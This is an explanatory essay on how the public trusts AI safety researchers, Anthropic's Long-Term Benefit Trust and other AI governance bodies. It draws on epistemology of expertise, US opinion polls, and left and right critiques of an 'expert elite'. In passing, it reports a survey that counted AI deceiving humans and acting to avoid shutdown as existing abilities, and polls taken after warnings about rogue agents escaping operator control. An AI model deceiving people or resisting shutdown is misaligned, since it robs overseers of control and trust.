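# Public trust in AI safety researchers and lab governance bodies as an expert elite

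## Who are the AI safety experts, and what does trusting them involve?

AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. They work in companies, universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes, and are a small minority of AI scientists. Lab governance bodies are the boards, trusts and committees that hold formal power over an AI company's safety decisions or advise on them. Company leaders are a separate group, though they do much of the public talking about AI risk. These distinctions matter when reading opinion polls, because pollsters have mostly asked about AI scientists and company leaders, mostly in the United States, and seldom about the people who assess the dangers.

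AI safety experts provide the public with risk assessments, which are specialists' judgements of how likely and how severe a harm from AI is. An assessment may be a published probability of catastrophe or a company's safety report on a new model. Very few readers can check these judgements, so they can only decide how far to rely on them. It helps to know who made the assessment, who paid for it and what its author could do about the result.

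### The actors, their money and their powers

Safety staff inside companies work closest to the systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays its employees in salary and shares. The company raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). NPR puts the combined holdings of its 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each if the figure excludes the seven co-founders' stakes. If it includes them, at more than $20 billion each, the other employees average at most about $17 million. Safety staff can test models and raise objections. In April 2026, internal tests led Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. But executives and directors decide what to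 release, and a researcher who loses the argument can resign and object publicly. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that it and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

University researchers are paid by their universities and get much of their research money from grants. One well-known example is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI there in 2016. Some of the grant money in this field comes from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Academics can publish, testify and advise, but they have no right to inspect a model that a company has not released.

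Independent evaluators are organisations outside an AI company that test its models or examine its safety practices. One of them, the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, but the companies give it free access to their models and free tokens, the units they use to measure usage. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's Elizabeth Barnes conceded that the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and listed the free access among them. She also described a looser rule on gifts, under which METR would accept them from individual lab employees within limits. METR cannot stop a company from releasing a model, and its influence depends on what it publishes and on whether companies give it access.

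Government institutes run on public money. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but depends on companies' cooperation. It also helps fund METR, so these categories overlap. In the United States, developers may submit new models to federal agencies for security checks before release, but NPR reports that this is entirely voluntary.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has unusually strong formal powers for a governance body. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees own no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. They have no part in day-to-day decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and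 can only change the board above him.

Reports differ on how much of the board the trustees control. NPR says they appoint four of the seven directors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* says they choose three outright, while the fourth needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. That article is a weaker source because it is a rewrite of a news agency story. The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the committee's two members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

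### The novice and the two experts

Suppose one AI researcher puts the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe this century at 20 per cent and another puts it below one in a thousand. Both have doctorates and sound sure. What should a layperson think?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the standard version of this difficulty in *Experts* (2001). A scientist can rate a colleague by comparing the colleague's claims with her own opinions on the subject. A novice has no such opinions, or none that he is prepared to rely on, but must still choose between the experts. Goldman defines an expert in the strong sense as someone who has many true beliefs about a domain and the skill to apply them to new questions. In a weaker sense, anyone who knows the evidence and the state of the debate is an expert, even if she is wrong on the main point. The pessimist and the optimist about AI may both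 be experts in the weaker sense, but the layperson wants to know which of them, if either, is an expert in the strong sense.

He could try to settle the question himself. A 2024 reply to Goldman, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, calls this extremely unpromising, since training gives experts a significant advantage. The alternative is to judge the experts, and Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for doing so: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

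Most premises in a dispute about AI catastrophe, such as claims about what training does to a model's goals, are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can still see how each side responds to the other's arguments. If the pessimist rebuts each of the optimist's points and the optimist does not rebut the pessimist's, that is some evidence that the pessimist knows more. Goldman thinks this evidence is tricky to use, because well-coached witnesses and skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are. The same difficulty arises in the AI debate, where both sides have practised speakers.

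Counting heads seems safer, and here Goldman makes his most useful point. Let H be the hypothesis that the risk is high, and let X and Y stand for two experts each believing H. The weight of their joint opinion is a ratio, which splits into two factors:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first factor is the weight of X's opinion alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second factor equals one and Y adds nothing.

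In an invented example, a novice starts with a 10 per cent belief in H, and X is three times as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. Hearing X endorse H should move the novice to 25 per cent. If Y echoes X 80 per cent of the time whether or not H is true, Y's agreement should leave the novice at 25 per cent. If Y instead checks X's reasoning, and agrees 80 per cent of the time when H is true but only 40 per cent when it is false, Y's agreement should move the novice to 40 per cent.

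A hundred signatures on a warning about AI may be worth a hundred opinions or little more than one, depending on how the signatories came to their views. The same goes for sceptics who took their views from one famous colleague. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument holds in general and says that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even if Coady is right, a novice who knows nothing about how a group formed its opinion can't infer much from its size.

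On Goldman's account, credentials are an indirect form of agreement, because an institution certifies people who have mastered the methods and facts that it considers fundamental. Credentials work best in a settled field, and the study of AI catastrophe is hardly settled. The Long-Term Benefit Trust illustrates the difficulty. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists its members in October 2026 as Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. All four are distinguished (Bernanke has a Nobel prize in economics), but none made his name in AI. A layperson can infer from their credentials that they are able people, but can infer rather little about whether they can judge a dangerous model.

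An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to sponsor studies of their more promising drugs, so the gap may not all be bias, but it is too large to ignore. In AI, interests can bias experts in either direction. An employee with millions in company stock has a reason to find the product safe, while a researcher whose donors worry about catastrophe has a reason to keep finding grounds for worry. Goldman also warns of biases shared by a whole research community, such as a habit of overstating its evidence to attract funding. These are much harder for a novice to detect.

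Novices can also look at experts' track records, which Goldman thinks may be their best evidence. In his example, only an astronomer can predict a solar eclipse for a given day in 2130, but anyone in the right town can look up that day and see whether the prediction was right. Estimates of the risk of catastrophe are hard to check this way. A century without disaster would not refute the 20 per cent estimate, which gave that outcome an 80 per cent chance, and a disaster would provide evidence too late to be useful.

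Smaller predictions can be checked along the way. METR keeps a list of things AI systems will probably be able to do eventually, and it has removed finding new cybersecurity exploits because systems can now do it. A run of correct predictions like this would be good evidence that a forecaster understands where AI capabilities are going. It would be weaker evidence about whether those capabilities will end in catastrophe, which is what the pessimist and the optimist disagree about.

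### Competence, integrity and benevolence

Trust is the willingness to rely on someone's judgement or conduct without being able to check it. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, 1995) traces it to three beliefs about the other party, namely that they are able, have integrity, and mean well by the person relying on them. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Friederike Hendriks, Dorothe Kienhues and Rainer Bromme, 2015) presents a questionnaire that measures trust in experts on three similar dimensions. Respondents rate an expert between pairs of opposite adjectives, such as competent and incompetent or honest and dishonest, and the answers give separate scores for expertise, integrity and benevolence.

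Most of Goldman's evidence bears on competence, with evidence about interests the main exception. But people can consistently consider AI companies competent without trusting their integrity or benevolence. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that the companies "know better than anyone their models", to the extent that anyone understands them. Someone could agree and still doubt the integrity of staff with large shareholdings, who might not report bad news candidly. Or he could believe their reports but doubt their benevolence, suspecting that they care more about investors, or about people a thousand years from now, than about him. A researcher can also act with benevolence but without integrity, for example by exaggerating a danger to alert the public.

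Kahn reports that when Anthropic appointed Stubbs, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, praised him for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". She was praising his integrity, which may be the sensible thing to look for in a trustee, but this will not reassure someone who worries that the trustees don't understand AI.

A person or body is trustworthy if they deserve to be trusted. People can trust a body that is not trustworthy or distrust one that is, and a poll on trust cannot show whether either has happened. Distrust can also be warranted. The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to hold Anthropic to its mission, but all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve it, according to NPR. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over safety the founders and employees could "ally against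 the trustee and neutralize their control rights". The experts quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society.

A citizen who declines to rely on the Trust for these reasons understands it quite well. However, Gadinis credits the agreement between the Trust and the founders with helping to delay the release of Mythos for several months, although he notes that Anthropic felt it was ahead of its competitors at the time. A campaign that raised public confidence in the Trust without changing its powers would not make it more trustworthy.

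### Three complaints in the word "elite"

An expert elite is a small group whose specialist standing gives it influence over others, and whose members seem to the public to share interests, values or backgrounds that the public does not. People who use "elite" as a criticism may mean quite different things.

One complaint is that experts are condescending and treat a layperson's worry as a lack of education. This is mostly about manner and respect, and an expert can be condescending while being right about AI and having nothing to gain.

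Another complaint is self-interest. Critics point to the employees' shares, the evaluators' need for access or the donors' priorities, and what they doubt is the experts' integrity or benevolence. Movement between overseers and the companies they oversee adds to this doubt. Kahn reports that in August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the Long-Term Benefit Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Kahn does not suggest that he did anything improper, but a suspicious reader will wonder how firmly trustees press a company that might later employ them.

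The remaining complaint is that experts decide without consent. It concerns perceived legitimacy, the belief that a body has the right to decide even when one dislikes its decision, and people can raise it even if they fully trust the experts involved. Science-related populism, the view that ordinary people's common sense should prevail over an academic elite, goes further and also disputes the experts' claim to know better. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, and Anthropic provided for the trustees to elect their own successors. A president nominated Bernanke to chair the Federal Reserve and the Senate confirmed him, whereas the Trust itself appointed him as a trustee. A person could think him able, honest and kind, and still ask who gave him a say over a technology that affects everybody, as they could of a humbler or poorer economist in his place.

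## How far does the public trust AI researchers, companies and governments on AI?

Americans trust independent experts on AI much more than they trust AI companies or their own government. But in the largest survey to ask about these experts, less than a majority of respondents said they trusted them. Pollsters rarely specify who the experts are, and nearly all of the evidence comes from the United States.

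### Researchers and independent experts

Americans trust AI researchers at universities most for guidance on AI safety, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). International bodies came next, followed by AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. About one respondent in five trusted nobody. Bryson Gillette, a consultancy, interviewed 2,000 US adults online, through text messages and a panel, between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It did the survey for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

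Many AI safety researchers work in universities and non-profits, so this ranking comes closest to measuring trust in them directly. It is still imprecise, because "AI researchers at universities" includes AI scientists who have never worked on safety, and some respondents may have been thinking of professors in general.

The groups most likely to trust nobody include people who have never used AI (35 per cent), people who say they know nothing about it (31 per cent), Republican women (31 per cent), conservatives (29 per cent) and rural residents (29 per cent). Unfamiliarity could explain some of this. But 30 per cent of those who are very concerned about AI's long-term impact also trust nobody, not even the researchers who share their concern.

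Bryson Gillette also tested respondents on what AI can already do. Of the quarter or so who scored highest, 26 per cent trusted nobody, somewhat more than in the whole sample. The lowest scorers, 15 per cent of the sample, trusted university researchers, non-profit researchers, and company executives and engineers about equally. People who know more about AI seem to be choosier about whom they trust, and less inclined to trust companies. However, a high score partly reflects having heard about the dangers that the sponsor campaigns on, because the test counted deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down as things AI can already do.

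The sponsor may also have influenced the answers through what respondents read during the survey. They read descriptions of "Expert-level" and "Superhuman" AI, including a statement that critics warn of extreme risks. The trust results come last in the published slides. If the trust question also came last in the interview, respondents answered it after reading about those risks and may have trusted the companies less as a result.

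However, a sponsor with quite different interests found a similar pattern. Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025, and published the results in June 2026. Forty-three per cent of respondents trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20 per cent each for the federal government and international bodies, 19 per cent for state and local government and 15 per cent for AI companies.

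As an AI company, Anthropic has no obvious reason to exaggerate the public's distrust of AI companies, so the 15 per cent figure is fairly credible in that respect. It has more reason to favour the 43 per cent figure for independent experts, because it was proposing mandatory independent safety tests for the most advanced models. The survey counted people who answered "don't know" in the total, so the 57 per cent who did not express trust in independent experts did not all distrust them.

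The 15 per cent figure probably understates how many people would believe a company's engineers on a technical point, because the wording refers to "decisions". Someone may think that Anthropic's engineers understand AI better than anybody and still deny that they should decide what happens to it. That person would count as not trusting AI companies, although the objection is to their legitimacy rather than their competence.

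International bodies did much better in Bryson Gillette's ranking, where they came second, than in Anthropic's survey, where they only drew level with the federal government. Bryson Gillette also asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. The most popular answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with the technology companies fourth. This does not fit well with one explanation for the gap between the surveys, that people will take advice from an international body but do not want it to make decisions. People may be more reassured by the word "scientific" than put off by the word "international", but the two surveys differ in too many other ways to be sure.

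The roughly 6 per cent of Anthropic's respondents who used AI every day both at work and at home expressed more trust than other respondents in every institution on the list, including AI companies. Experience may have reassured them, or trusting people may take up new technology sooner, but a single survey cannot separate these explanations.

### AI companies and their leaders

The most recent detailed figures on trust in AI company leaders come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026). The poll surveyed US adults after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, systems that act on their own and escape their operators' control. It found that 45 per cent had no trust at all in these leaders and 29 per cent had "not so much", a total of 74 per cent. Another 21 per cent had some trust, and 3 per cent had a lot.

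In the same poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked what concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents doing so. Many people may therefore distrust the leaders because of what they expect powerful people to do with AI, whether or not anyone loses control of it.

The 73 per cent also depends heavily on the wording, because a person can be somewhat concerned about a disaster they think unlikely. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from October 2026 in which 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI.

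A later survey by Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, asked about the leaders of the technology industry as a whole. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports that 33 per cent of US adults in November 2026 had confidence in these leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for any other group Pew asked about.

Opinions of the companies are only slightly more favourable. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026, which asked how much confidence they had that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Two per cent answered a great deal, 6 per cent quite a bit, 25 per cent some, 38 per cent not too much and 21 per cent none. Most of the rest were not sure.

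*National AI Toplines* (2025), a survey by the campaign group Demand Progress, asked a blunter question and got a more negative result. It asked 2,257 likely voters online on 24 and 25 November 2025 whether they trusted or distrusted the technology companies developing AI "to adequately prioritize safety". Twelve per cent trusted them and 70 per cent distrusted them, including majorities of both Democrats (78 per cent) and Republicans (58 per cent). The question offered no middle option such as "some" trust, so people with mild doubts had to choose a side or say they did not know.

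Trust in businesses more broadly was improving until 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on an annual survey by Gallup and Bentley University, reports that 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. Gallup calls the drop slight, and trust was still a little higher than in 2023 and 2024.

The change was much bigger among people aged 18 to 29. The share with at least some trust fell from 30 to 20 per cent in a year, while the share with none rose from 29 to 41 per cent. Fear of the unfamiliar does not seem to explain this, because knowledge of AI rose in every age group over the previous two years. However, "businesses" includes every bank and shop that uses AI, so the result is weak evidence about trust in the few companies that build the most powerful models.

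### Government and the political parties

The public trusts the government on AI no more than it trusts the companies. In Pew's February survey, 67 per cent of adults had not too much or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in August 2024. Only 5 per cent had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence.

The modest change in the total hides a reversal between the parties. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the shares with little or no confidence, counting independents with the party they lean towards:

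| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Between August 2024 and February 2026, lack of confidence in government fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 20 points among Democrats. The change of president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump may explain these shifts. Sampling error is not a plausible explanation, because the 2026 margins of error are a little over 2 points for each party.

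Confidence in government on AI seems to depend a good deal on who is in government, and less on anything its AI specialists have done. A survey on a different subject, trust in information from federal agencies, supports this. AP-NORC (2026), the polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, ran it with the group USAFacts. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with at least moderate trust rose from 26 to 49 per cent among Republicans and fell from 72 to 41 per cent among Democrats.

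The companies' figures are harder to explain, because no election changed who runs them. The total stayed at 59 per cent only because a fall in doubt among Republicans offset a rise among Democrats. Democrats may have come to associate the industry with the Trump administration. Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group, reminded about 1,800 respondents that the president had hosted a White House dinner for technology leaders, and 42 per cent agreed that such events let companies exert undue influence on policymakers. This shows some suspicion of the relationship, but not that the suspicion caused Democrats to lose confidence.

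Gallup, by contrast, found that Republicans' trust in businesses on AI fell from 41 to 35 per cent between 2025 and 2026, the largest drop of any political group, though they remain the most trusting. Pew compared 2024 with 2026, so Republicans' trust in companies could have risen over the two years overall but fallen in the second. Or Republicans may view AI developers differently from businesses in general.

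Trust in scientists also differs by party. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 for the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Although about 85 per cent of both Republicans and Democrats thought AI at least somewhat risky for society, the two groups differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. This difference in perceived benevolence fits Bryson Gillette's finding that conservatives are among the groups most likely to trust nobody.

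Neither major US party has gained much from public worry about AI. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports an AP-NORC poll from October 2026 in which about four in ten Americans trusted neither party to handle AI. Nearly two in ten trusted both equally, and the rest were split between the two parties. Only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. In the same poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

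People can doubt the government's ability to regulate AI and still want it to be involved. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026, 68 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 per cent thought it had done too much. In Anthropic's survey, 71 per cent wanted the government to be involved in AI's development and regulation, although only 20 per cent trusted the federal government to make the decisions.

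These answers can be consistent, since a person may have little confidence in a regulator precisely because it has not regulated. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who took part in the AP-NORC poll, wanted protections for children and privacy but doubted that either party would provide them. She said of the politicians, "You're all just sitting there."

### Comparing the polls

The table shows the main results. Answers of "some" trust or confidence count as trust wherever the pollster offered that option, so several figures suggest more trust than the headlines did.

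| Who, and trusted to do what | Trust level | Survey | Country and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| University AI researchers, to give guidance on AI safety | Ranked first | Bryson Gillette | US, Sept–Oct 2025 |
| Nobody, to give guidance on AI safety | About 20% | Bryson Gillette | US, Sept–Oct 2025 |
| Independent experts, to make decisions on AI | 43% | Anthropic | US, Nov–Dec 2025 |
| International bodies, to make decisions on AI | 20% | Anthropic | US, Nov–Dec 2025 |
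| Federal government, to make decisions on AI | 20% | Anthropic | US, Nov–Dec 2025 |
| State and local government, to make decisions on AI | 19% | Anthropic | US, Nov–Dec 2025 |
| AI companies, to make decisions on AI | 15% | Anthropic | US, Nov–Dec 2025 |
| AI companies, to prioritise safety | 12% | Demand Progress | US, Nov 2025 |
| US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | 33% | Gottfried and colleagues | US, Feb 2026 |
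| US government, to regulate AI effectively | 25% | Gottfried and colleagues | US, Feb 2026 |
| Businesses, to use AI responsibly | 27% | Gallup | US, 2026 |
| Leaders of AI companies, in general | 24% | Quinnipiac University Poll | US, Sept 2026 |
| Neither political party, to handle AI | About 40% | Los Angeles Times | US, Oct 2026 |
| Technology leaders, to act in the public's interest | 33% | Pew Research Center | US, Nov 2026 |

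Subtracting one survey's figures from another's would be a mistake, because the result depends on which answers count as confidence. In Pew's survey, 8 per cent of Americans have "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence in the companies, and the figure rises to 33 per cent if "some" is included. The 15 per cent in Anthropic's survey lies between these figures, so a commentator could make either survey's respondents look more trusting by choosing whether to count "some".

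Differences between polls can also be mistaken for changes over time. In February 2026, 59 per cent of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in AI companies, and in September 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. The 15-point gap may not mean that distrust rose, because people may judge a chief executive more harshly than a company. Pew also offered a "not sure" option, which 6 per cent chose, and surveyed people mainly online, whereas Quinnipiac's interviewers usually telephone them. Any of these differences could account for some of the gap.

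The questions also concern different parts of trust. Regulating AI "effectively" is mostly a matter of competence, developing it "responsibly" is closer to integrity, and acting in the public's best interests is benevolence. Trust in AI systems is a separate matter. An earlier release, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that 21 per cent of the 1,397 US adults polled from 19 to 23 March thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. A headline about "trust in AI" might refer to any of these kinds of trust.

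A large sample does not correct for differences in question wording. Anthropic's national margin of error is only 0.6 points, but it covers chance in the selection of respondents, not the effect of asking about "decisions" instead of "guidance". The safe comparisons are between answers to the same question, such as the 28-point gap between independent experts and AI companies in Anthropic's survey, or the changes between 2024 and 2026 in Pew's.

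### Outside the United States

The American figures may be a poor guide to other countries. Democrats' confidence in the US government on AI shifted by 20 points over an 18-month period in which the presidency changed hands, and there is no reason to think British or Japanese opinion moved with it. In a country where people think well of the civil service, trust in government regulators might be much closer to trust in independent experts.

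The wider research also leans towards the United States. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published between 2011 and 2025. Of these, 28 per cent covered the United States, 9 per cent the United Kingdom, 8 per cent China, and 6 per cent each Japan and Australia. Only about a tenth compared several countries.

The review also found that "trust" was by far the most common term researchers used for the public's relationship with AI. It appeared on average more than 100 times per paper, although only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about it. Its meanings ranged from the reliability of a system to faith in the institution that uses it. For example, a patient may trust an AI diagnosis because she trusts the hospital. International comparisons of "trust in AI" may therefore largely reflect trust in institutions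 such as hospitals and governments, and provide very little information about trust in AI safety researchers.

### Questions that pollsters have not asked

None of these polls mentions safety researchers inside AI companies or lab governance bodies. Bryson Gillette came closest, with an answer option for "AI company executives and engineers", but that option groups people who decide to release a model with people who may have argued against it. The polls also don't mention independent evaluators such as METR or government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, though respondents may have thought of them as "independent experts".

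YouGov again asked about the leaders of major AI companies in *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a daily question from 13 November. Annenberg's two surveys of 2026 covered jobs, data centres, children's safety and other topics, but had no question on trust in researchers, companies or boards. Annenberg has separately compared AI scientists with other scientists.

Public trust in company safety staff is therefore very uncertain. It might be near the 43 per cent that independent experts receive if people think of them mainly as experts, or near the companies' 15 per cent if people think of them mainly as employees. A pollster could test this fairly cheaply by describing a safety researcher to everyone, with the same qualifications and warning, but telling a random third that she works for a university, another third a non-profit and the rest an AI company.

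Trust in governance boards would be harder to poll. Tech Oversight found that 44 per cent of its respondents had no opinion of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI and one of the best-known people in the industry. Far fewer people are likely to have heard of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If a poll asked whether they trusted it, most would be reacting to the pollster's one-sentence description. Their answers would depend heavily on whether that description mentioned that the trustees own no shares or that the founders and shareholders can dissolve the Trust.

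## Are AI safety experts seen as an elite, and by whom?

The best-known accusations that AI safety researchers form a self-serving elite come from White House advisers, a writer on technology culture and a few academics. Surveys give little sign that the wider public shares these specific accusations. Americans do think less of AI scientists than of scientists in general, largely because they expect AI scientists' work to create new problems and doubt that these scientists share their values. When they object to who decides AI's future, they seem to mean the owners of AI companies. These surveys covered only Americans, and none asked specifically about AI safety researchers.

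### The charge from the right

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or one firm in it, shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

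As he saw it, safety researchers supply the fears that a company uses to frighten the public, and politicians respond with rules. The rules cost small competitors more than they cost the company, which ends up with less competition.

A month later Sacks widened the charge from one company to a movement. According to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), he claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion manufacturing the public's distrust of AI. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI catastrophe. She lists hundreds of them and traces much of their money to a few effective altruist donors: Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted after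 his exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. She concludes that the movement is "a top down one" with no grassroots.

Sacks cited polling as evidence that the donors' money had worked. In China, 83 per cent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States. But the two countries differ in their politics, press and recent economic growth, any of which could affect how people feel about a new technology. To support his claim, Sacks would need to show that American opinion of AI worsened after the donors started spending, or worsened most among the people their campaigns reached.

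Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, made a different complaint. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". He objects to people deciding for others without their consent, and that objection would apply even if every safety researcher were sincere and unpaid. California's elected legislature passed the law in question, but people in the other 49 states had no vote on it.

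### The charge from the left

Academic critics on the left object to the same people for nearly opposite reasons. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with abilities as broad as a human's, comes from seven related ideologies whose initials form the acronym "TESCREAL". These include effective altruism; longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future; and transhumanism, which advocates improving human beings through technology.

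Gebru and Torres trace this family of ideologies back to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century and think it has kept some of that movement's prejudices. They put people who promise that AGI will bring utopia in the same camp as people who warn that it could cause extinction. In their view, talk of "safety" helps AI companies escape accountability for the harm their systems do now. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can test such systems properly.

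Sacks thinks that safety talk leads to regulation of the industry, while Gebru and Torres think it helps the industry avoid blame, so their accounts are hard to reconcile. An idea's origins are also weak evidence about whether it is true, and a safety researcher could reject all seven ideologies and still worry about losing control of a powerful system. Gebru and Torres's argument is stronger as a claim about values. If a small group's unusual moral outlook determines which dangers receive money and attention, outsiders who do not share that outlook have a reason to object.

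In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues make a more sociological case, describing AI safety as a community that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, prize competitions and its own research. Its members spread into companies, universities and policy organisations, taking their shared assumptions with them. Because members recruit, share moral convictions and do research in the same places, newcomers may absorb the community's conclusions while learning its methods. Agreement among insiders would then be less informative than it looks, although many young fields have started in much the same way.

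### Money, careers and backgrounds

Some of the factual claims behind these charges are sound, including, it seems, the claim that funding is concentrated. Weiss-Blatt says that Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's grant-making organisation, is "by far" the largest donor, and in the reply that Roytburg quotes, Open Philanthropy defended its motives without disputing its share. But the four donors' total of more than $1 billion covers efforts to "study or mitigate" the risk, which include technical research as well as campaigning, so it does not support Sacks's description of it as the budget of a publicity campaign. The total is also small by the industry's standards, since Anthropic raised about 80 times as much when it went public.

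The donors and the companies are connected. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board and later went to work for Anthropic. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar moved from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to a senior job at the company. Sacks himself went from investing in technology companies to advising the president on how to regulate them. These cases show that people move between funders, companies and government, but not how often, or whether they do so more than specialists in fields such as banking or nuclear power. Some movement is hard to avoid in a field with few specialists.

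The evidence on demographics is indirect. Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises charitable funders, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. Men were two to three times as likely as women to know what effective altruism is. Awareness was highest between the ages of 25 and 45, rose with income and education, and was higher among people who had attended certain elite universities than among other university-educated people. Few people who have heard of effective altruism study AI safety, but the movement can only recruit from people who have heard of it, so the part of the field that came through it probably skews toward the same groups. *Pulse 2024*, the previous year's survey, found lower awareness among Black respondents, but no difference between racial groups was statistically reliable in 2025.

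The charge of regulatory capture is weaker. Anthropic did push for regulation. Nolan reports that it was the only major AI company to back SB 53, a California law requiring more transparency from leading developers, and that it opposed a federal proposal to block state AI rules for ten years. But capture of the kind Sacks describes needs rules that burden start-ups. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* explains that the California law and New York's similar RAISE Act apply only to the largest developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

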